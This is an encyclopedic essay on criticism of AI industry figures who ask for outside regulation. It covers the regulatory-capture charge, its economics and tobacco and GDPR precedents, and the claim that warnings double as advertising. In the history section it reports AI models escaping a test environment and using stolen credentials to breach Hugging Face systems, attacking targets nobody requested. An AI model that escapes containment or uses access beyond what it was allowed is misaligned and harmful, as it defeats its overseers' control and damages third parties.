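# Criticism of AI researchers who call for outside regulation, and the credibility of industry warnings

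## Who has asked for outside regulation of AI, and what critics say of them

Since 2023, many people who build artificial intelligence have said publicly that their work may be dangerous, and have asked for someone outside their companies to constrain it. They mostly mean frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Their gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Their requests vary widely, but nearly all are for some form of third-party regulation, in which a body other than the developer, such as a regulator, a licensing agency or an independent auditor, constrains or checks the developer's work.

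Critics say that calls for outside regulation serve the people who make them. Some think the danger is made up, while others think it is real but still distrust the companies. People on both sides make the debate harder to follow by talking about "the AI industry" as if everyone in it were asking for the same thing, when the people giving the warnings have different employers, stakes and proposals.

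### The people who warn

Company leaders get most of the attention. The main ones are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Any rule for frontier AI would bind their firms and their rivals' firms, so they are interested parties who stand to gain or lose depending on whether people believe them.

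Researchers employed by those companies are a separate group. Their largest joint statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. Researchers may also have a stake through stock in their employer, but they do not set company policy and sometimes contradict it. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the statement in July 2026. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company should handle its own safety, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

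Scientists without company ties have also asked for outside regulation, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined them in 2023 when he left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the harm AI might do. These scientists have an interest in protecting their reputations and research funding, but they do not sell frontier models.

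The groups overlap, and people move between them. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed a 2023 statement on extinction as Berkeley professors and *Pacing the Frontier* as vice presidents, Song at Meta and Dragan at Google. Amodei and the chief scientists of several companies also signed the employees' statement, so it was not a protest by staff against management.

### The bodies they appeal to

The most ambitious requests go to legislatures and governments, which can bind every company, including those that disagree. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States.

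A licensing agency would decide in advance who may build such models. Altman suggested in 2023 that the US government license developers it trusted to train AI responsibly. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint open letter on AI licensing.

Auditors have a narrower job. They check a developer's work and report on it, but they may have no power to stop anything. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Hassabis wants a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US securities industry's own regulator, and expects the AI industry would have to fund it. Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release,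 because he doubts that government officials understand the technology well enough to judge. An auditor paid by the developer, a body funded by the industry and a direct competitor would all count as third parties, so a third-party reviewer is not necessarily independent.

Finally, some people ask international bodies for regulation, or ask governments to create such bodies. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort because, it argues, competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

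Critics of the industry ask for outside regulation too, so the dispute is not simply between people who want rules and people who don't. The AI Now Institute, a research group, joined civil-society organisations in calling for laws instead of voluntary measures. These laws would require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, with sanctions for violations.

### From the pause letter to September 2026

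The first well-known appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI developers to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called for new regulatory authorities and for government tracking of large pools of computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories. The institute's count eventually reached 31,810.

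Executives of the major AI companies did not sign the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted their absence, which counts against the claim that the leading firms started the alarm for their own benefit. But some signatories had commercial interests of their own. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture ran smaller AI companies, and Musk was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. A pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back the leader while leaving its competitors free to catch up. When asked about other countries, the institute said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

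Two months later, the leaders of the largest companies did sign a warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by its release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; company scientists such as Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI; and academics including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

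This statement contains no request for a law and names no body to make one, though people often cite it as a call for regulation. It is good evidence of what the signatories were willing to say about the danger, but it gives almost no evidence of which rules they wanted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more specific appeal, an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly everything. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories.

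The argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). The employees' statement came out soon afterwards. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on 28 July, and more signed later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause.

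The events that made the subject front-page news took five days. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, rather than fake, and said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was worried about the future.

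Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making a model's actions match human values and intentions.) Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also described the current risks as low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said on the same day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

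Berkowitz (2026) gives a timeline of Saturday 12 September in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk shared it with the comment "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work.

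In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and in the Hugging Face incident AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company), coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Much of the public argument has nevertheless been about a "pause", a word that fits the 2023 letter and Sanders's bill much better than Amodei's plan.

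Other executives disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "we don't need any new laws", arguing that market forces already reward safe products. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed slower, more deliberate development and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities". These executives also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train frontier models, and Meta competes with the firms that want everyone to slow down.

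### The charges

The most common accusation is that the rules would favour the firms that ask for them. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. In 2023 an AI researcher writing in The Conversation argued that licences would entrench Google, OpenAI and Microsoft and stifle small and open-source competitors. He quoted Mostaque's remark that licences "are a kinda moat", business jargon for protection against competitors. Mostaque made this criticism even though he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

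On the right, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration official who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". On the left, the digital rights group Fight for the Future also warns against rules that entrench the largest companies, but it wants Congress to regulate strictly, without letting the companies dictate the rules.

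A second charge is that the warnings advertise the product, because a company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote of Altman in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". In 2026 critics also suspected that the warnings were aimed at investors. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts and analysts had told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, at a time when both were considering stock market listings. The timing fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, since Altman had said in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared that OpenAI would not go public that year. Critics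 on the right more often suspect a political motive than a commercial one. Sacks also called the companies' campaign "an election-season psyop", and President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

The remaining charge is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Those who make it are chiefly researchers and campaigners concerned with surveillance, discrimination, labour and war. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the new focus on existential risk pushed aside existing dangers, and that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The Future of Life Institute had faced the same objection within days of its 2023 letter, and replied that the two sets of problems were not mutually exclusive. The right's usual complaint about priorities is that a slowdown would let China catch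 up, and it has no close equivalent to the charge of distraction. Amodei partly accepts the argument about China, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows.

### Three questions that people run together

These charges raise three separate questions: whether the people giving the warning are sincere, whether the warning is true, and whether the proposed rule is good. In much of the argument about AI regulation, people treat an answer to one question as an answer to another, usually by concluding that there is no danger because those who warn of it stand to profit.

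Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), which the group's director Evan Greer issued two days after Amodei's essay, shows that a critic can distrust the people warning about AI and still agree with them about the danger. Greer wrote that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but also that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". She wanted strict regulation soon, but wanted lawmakers to take their advice from independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". Amodei took the risks seriously in 2023 and signed the extinction statement, but he still thinks that a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment.

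Judging whether critics of the industry are sincere, whether their warning is true, and whether a proposed rule is good takes different kinds of evidence. What people give up for a belief helps show whether they are sincere. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic stock would have vested, though he kept stock in OpenAI. The models' behavior helps show whether the warning is true, and the breach at Hugging Face happened regardless of what OpenAI may gain by talking about it. An honest person can still propose a bad rule, because a rule's merit depends on what it would prevent and whom it would burden.

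Sacks's dare is useful because its result could be observed, but it is a weak test. A company that was lying about the danger would refuse to slow down alone, and so would one that believed its own warnings but expected a less careful rival to take the lead. A company that did slow down would show only that it was sincere, and the rules it wants might still keep out competitors.

Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so on some matters they have little to go on except the word of the people who can. On those matters, a speaker's motives are relevant to how much to believe, and accusations of self-interest are strongest.

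## How safety rules can benefit the companies that ask for them

A company that asks for a safety rule will usually have to pay for the tests, paperwork and staff needed to comply with it. The charge of regulatory capture makes sense only if the company gains more from the rule than it pays. Economists worked out when that happens long before anyone proposed rules for frontier AI, and the conditions are narrower than most people who make the charge seem to assume.

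### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry. Most people, by contrast, think governments regulate companies to protect the public.

Stigler asked what an industry would want from the state, which can force people to do things as no company can. An industry could ask for cash, but a subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing ones then have to share it. A barrier to new firms avoids this problem, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters let this happen because a rule costs each of them too little to be worth studying, while the industry gains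 enough to pay for a campaign.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, US states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks competed less with the railroads, as he would expect if organised interests shaped the limits. But when he tried to explain the dates at which states began licensing eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A retrospective in ProMarket fifty years after the article called his best-known sentence an overclaim.

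The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view, which fits AI better. He thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs are safe and effective, and an established company can afford this far more easily than a small one. The bank safety rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

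Bruce Yandle came to a similar view from inside government. In 1976 he joined a federal office that reviewed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that many of them already knew it. He also met industry representatives who feared he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained their fear by analogy with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

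The Baptists in Yandle's story may be sincere and right about alcohol, though people who use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" today often mean that the Baptists are dupes. The story also suggests a way to tell the two groups apart, by offering them a different law. The Baptists would welcome a Sunday closing law with strict policing of illegal sales, but it would ruin the bootleggers.

### When a costly rule pays

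The Sunday laws did not burden the bootleggers, but an AI company would have to obey the rules it asks for, so its gain is harder to explain. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) described how a firm can gain from a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. The paper compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large firm loses money from the start, and loses it faster than its competitors do. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

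Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. They now supply less at any given price, so the market price can rise. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Their equations imply that

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost × (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + d]

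where s is the dominant firm's market share, f is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and d is how strongly customers' demand responds to it. (Both responses are elasticities, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.) With s = 0.6, f = 2 and d = 1, the fraction is about 0.44. A rule that adds $9 a unit to the small firms' costs then lets the dominant firm charge about $4 more. If its own average cost rises by $2, it comes out ahead. If its cost rises by $9, like everyone else's, it loses. The gain also shrinks as d grows, so a company has less to gain where customers can easily turn to something the rule does not cover.

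Most of the proposed AI rules would instead raise fixed costs. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities pays roughly the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Because the cost of serving one more customer does not change, a rival that pays for the tests and stays in business has no reason to raise its prices. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can still profit from raising fixed costs, even when its own rise as much as its rivals' or more. For this to happen, a rival must leave the market or a new one must stay out, and the extra profit the firm earns without that rival must exceed its own cost of compliance.

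How much a company benefits from safety rules depends heavily on the details, as an invented example shows. Suppose a large AI developer earns $1,000 million a year and a small one earns $60 million, before any spending on compliance. If the small one closed, customers switching to the large one would bring it another $150 million.

| Rule | Small developer | Large developer's profit | Change for the large developer |
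|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays, earning $60m | $1,000m | None |
| Both pay $100m | Closes, since it would lose $40m | $1,050m | Gains $50m |
| Both pay $50m | Stays, earning $10m | $950m | Loses $50m |
| Only the large one pays $100m | Stays, earning $60m | $900m | Loses $100m |

When both developers face the same cost, the large one gains only if that cost is between $60 million and $150 million. A cheaper rule leaves the small developer in business, and a more expensive one costs the large developer more than the small one's customers are worth. If the rule costs $100 million, the large developer gains $50 million when it applies to both, but loses $100 million when the small developer is exempt.

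An exemption gives a small developer less protection if it wants to grow. Suppose it could expand until it earned $140 million, taking $120 million from the large developer, but would then lose its exemption. After paying for compliance it would have $40 million, less than the $60 million it earns by staying small, so it doesn't expand. The large developer ends up with $900 million instead of the $880 million it would have had with no rule and a bigger rival. A large company could therefore sincerely support an exemption for start-ups and still benefit from a rule that discourages them from growing.

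Driving out a rival is also worth less to each large company when more of them share the gain. If three large developers each pay $100 million and split the departing firm's $150 million between them, each loses $50 million. In Hviid and Olczak's model, too, each departure is worth more to the survivors than the one before. In the simplest textbook version, with identical firms and a monopoly profit of 100, driving out an only rival raises a firm's profit from 44 to 100, while driving out the sixth firm in a market raises it from about 8 to 11. Frontier AI has several large companies that could all afford to comply, so the motive to exclude small rivals is weaker than it would be for a company close to monopoly.

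### Cigarettes and website trackers

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had 50.4% of the US cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, and it supported a law to regulate cigarettes. The law, enacted in June 2009, gave the FDA power over cigarettes, which the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency did not have under existing law. Health advocates also supported the new law, but most smaller manufacturers opposed it. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

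Competitors complained that the law would restrict advertising and new products, the main ways for a smaller brand to win customers from a bigger one. Oneindia (2007) reported that some called an earlier version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and quoted an analyst who said that competitors did not want to be stuck at a 10% share with Camel. When the bill passed, the lawyer Marc Scheineson said that Philip Morris was betting that it could survive whatever the FDA required and that "some of their weaker competitors cannot" (Alston & Bird, *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones*, 2009).

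Philip Morris had other reasons to support the bill. Its parent company, Altria, said that doing so would strengthen its reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. Analysts thought it also wanted fewer lawsuits and more predictable rules. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) describes research in the company's internal documents, including a company survey in which 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe. The company had wanted a particular kind of regulation for years. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, cites an industry memo from 2000 that opposed treating tobacco as a "medical product" but supported "sensible regulation".

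It got some valuable provisions. The federal law preempted, or overrode, state laws on product standards and several other subjects. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), an article in PLoS Medicine, calls preemption a key tobacco industry strategy for blocking stronger controls. The law also required the FDA to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it might create demand for smuggled cigarettes, which gave companies grounds to sue over almost any rule they disliked.

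The tobacco case is good evidence that a dominant company can want regulation for selfish reasons even when health campaigners support the same law for good ones. It is weaker evidence that the law worked as Philip Morris hoped, because the complaints about competition were mostly predictions by rivals and analysts.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 paper by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the use of outside vendors, which supply services such as advertising and audience measurement, on more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, began in May 2018, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the market rose by 17%, largely because vendors owned by Google and Facebook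 gained share.

Arguments against AI regulation often cite the 17% figure, usually without its qualifications. Relative concentration measures shares of a market that had just shrunk, so a vendor could gain share while losing customers. The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had also faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Small vendors lost business because websites chose to drop them, whereas the small developer in the numerical example closed because it could not pay for compliance. The study shows that a rule can quickly shift a market towards large firms, but not that those firms wanted the rule or made more money because of it.

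### Licences for AI

On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take licences away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. He said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

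Some well-known technologists called this an attempt to shut out competition. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to cast AI executives who wanted regulation as bootleggers hoping for a government-protected cartel. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of extinction to get laws against open-source AI.

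These critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng has founded several, and Meta was giving away models that competed with the ones OpenAI sold. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser's interests, and their examples in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* included statements by LeCun and Andreessen. An accusation of capture can be a way of lobbying against a rule, but it may still be true, and a licensing requirement could help the companies that already have a licence.

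Keeping out competitors through compliance costs is probably the least plausible way for safety rules to benefit the companies that ask for them. Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist at a US think tank who thought it made no sense to talk of regulation keeping out newcomers when training a single model could cost a billion dollars. If a developer is spending $1 billion to train a model, a $20 million compliance bill adds 2%. That will not keep out many companies that could otherwise afford to compete, though the same bill could matter to a developer that spends far less and is just above the threshold for regulation.

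An agency's power to refuse or delay applications is more worrying, because money does not help the applicant. The airline board Stigler described used this power to keep new trunk lines out for decades. The licence Altman proposed would have carried the same risk. A duty to test models and publish the results would carry much less of it, because a new company could comply without anyone's permission.

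A licensing standard might also favour companies that already meet it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their current practices into law, which would cost them little extra and force competitors to match them. This is the cheap product standard that Salop and Scheffman described. Good safety rules often work the same way, because they require careful practice from companies that are not already careful. Whether such a rule is capture depends on whether the practice makes anyone safer.

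### Models that anyone can download

The objection is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that developers of these models often cannot monitor how people use them. Developers also cannot guarantee several other safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards, often with very little computing power.

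A rule that required every frontier developer to monitor misuse could cost OpenAI very little, since people use its main models through its own servers. For an open-weight developer, the same rule could amount to a ban on releasing the model. Having more money would not help, which is why both Meta and start-ups objected. Exempting small companies would not solve the problem either, because it comes from how the developer distributes the model.

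Such a rule is hard on open-weight developers because users can strip out a model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back, but these are also the reasons for having the rule. They matter a great deal if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Whether to restrict a particular open model depends on how much danger it adds to what people can already do without it. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, and that this might change with later models. A fair rule would depend on evidence about the model's abilities, and it would be suspicious if a company wanted to restrict open weights regardless of that evidence.

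### Exemptions for small developers

Lawmakers usually try to protect small developers with a threshold, so that a rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to companies above a certain size. In the numerical example, this removes the large developer's gain from driving out its existing small rival. A company that wanted a rule mainly to hurt small competitors would therefore probably resist exemptions or push for a low threshold. Altman's testimony in favour of sparing start-ups is some evidence against that motive, but he left the threshold open. The positions companies later took on particular bills are better evidence of what they wanted.

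Thresholds also go out of date. Ball points out that as the frontier advances, a threshold that now covers only the largest companies will later cover smaller ones that may not be able to comply. He also notes that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. He prefers to regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models. That would fix part of the problem, but a company would still face a sudden cost when it crossed the threshold.

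The exemptions are consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that governments often favour them when handing out benefits. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import 3.8%. An exemption can therefore also be a form of capture, if the public interest does not justify it. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from requirements. Another described industry attempts to raise the Act's computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

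### Stricter rules or weaker ones

Andreessen and LeCun used "capture" in its older sense, in which large companies get strict rules to keep out small ones. Capture can also leave rules too weak, and research on AI has found much more concern about this second kind.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, research groups and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so a rule that served the public would not qualify even if a company wanted it. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

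| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials and meet them at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research through funding and partnerships |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what officials get to know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for prestigious people |
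| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and their coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money or favours to politicians |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of bodies that set standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Swamp officials with material |

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it applied. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that has since weakened. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

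These are the opinions of a small group, collected before the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. Each count is the number of interviews in which a channel came up, not a measure of how often companies use it or how well it works. It is still telling that people who followed AI policy for a living, and did not work for the developers, mostly worried about the opposite of what Andreessen described.

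In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), a team led from Trinity College Dublin, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles for their relevance. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none.

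The number is less conclusive than it seems. Each instance is a reported tactic, and some of the tactics, such as hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, may have no effect on any regulation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. The choice of articles also made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the experts' selection and 3% of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but another team might well have reached a different total.

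The arguments in the articles are more useful for judging whether companies wanted stricter or looser rules. The researchers judged that 49 of the 100 articles contained arguments justifying capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Others were based on national interest, competitiveness, or the need for governments to wait until the technology had matured. These are arguments for fewer rules. However, the study was not designed to detect companies seeking strict rules to burden competitors. None of its 27 mechanisms is specifically about that strategy, although its categories for lobbying and standard-setting could include it. Its Reuters articles also stop in March 2025, well before the appeals of 2026.

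Together, the two studies suggest that the usual danger in AI policy is industry pressure for weaker rules. They cannot rule out that a particular company wants a particular strict rule for selfish reasons, and the tobacco law suggests that the two kinds of capture can occur together. Philip Morris asked for federal regulation and also got protection from stricter state rules. Wei and colleagues list the same arrangement, a poor federal policy that overrides state ones, among the possible results of capture in AI. Whether a company is asking for more regulation or less depends on how the rule it wants compares with the rules it would otherwise face.

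## How a warning can serve as advertising

A company could profit from warning people about its product even if no government acted on the warning. Critics accuse AI companies of doing this, reasoning that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must also be smart enough to help with your business. The blogger Scott Alexander gives this fair summary of the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), though he thinks the charge is false.

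### Why danger might sell

The argument has four steps:

1. A product that could cause a catastrophe must be very powerful.
2. Customers and investors want powerful products.
3. A warning of catastrophe therefore makes them willing to pay more.
4. Companies know this, and it is why they give the warnings.

Many people who call the industry's warnings advertising don't claim that advertising is the motive. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the risks can be real and the warnings can still be "both alarmist and advertising". He argues that companies hoping to be worth a trillion dollars need to sell something extraordinary, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He considers the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not".

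But a dangerous product isn't always a powerful one. A car with bad brakes is dangerous because it works badly, and nobody would pay extra for it. Some AI dangers are like this. A business that gives an AI agent its passwords wants the agent to follow instructions, so news like the breach at Hugging Face should put it off. Other dangers come from abilities that customers want. A model that can find software flaws for a criminal can also find them for the company that wrote the software. The advertising argument should therefore work better for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control, though critics are at least as likely to call the latter advertising. Investors may be harder to put off than customers if they expect the company to fix the problem later.

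Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and in some of the commercials AI organises book clubs, writes children's fan letters and handles eulogies. Companies seem to make AI look friendly when they pay to advertise it to the public. This is some evidence that fear doesn't help sell AI to ordinary customers, but it is little evidence about investors.

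If companies were using warnings as advertising, they would probably hold back models that later turned out to be fairly harmless, and warn more when they needed money. Investors would respond by paying more. An honest company with a powerful model might look similar in some ways, so an important test is whether the danger was as great as the company claimed.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mostly criticizing people outside the industry, such as academics and journalists, who believed companies' boasts and presented them as dangers. When a company claims its product can control what people think and an appalled critic agrees, the company gets a free endorsement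 of a claim nobody has checked.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI systems that cannot do what their makers claim, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. But people don't express emotions in a uniform way, so software cannot reliably read them from faces. Merkley's warning would support the makers' claim that the software works. It might also lead to a ban on the software at protests while employers went on using it to judge job applicants, who would suffer from its errors.

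Merkley's warning was criti-hype because the product didn't work. Someone who warned in 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city also agreed with its builders about its power, but was right. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore assumes that the product's claimed abilities are exaggerated, which critics have to show separately.

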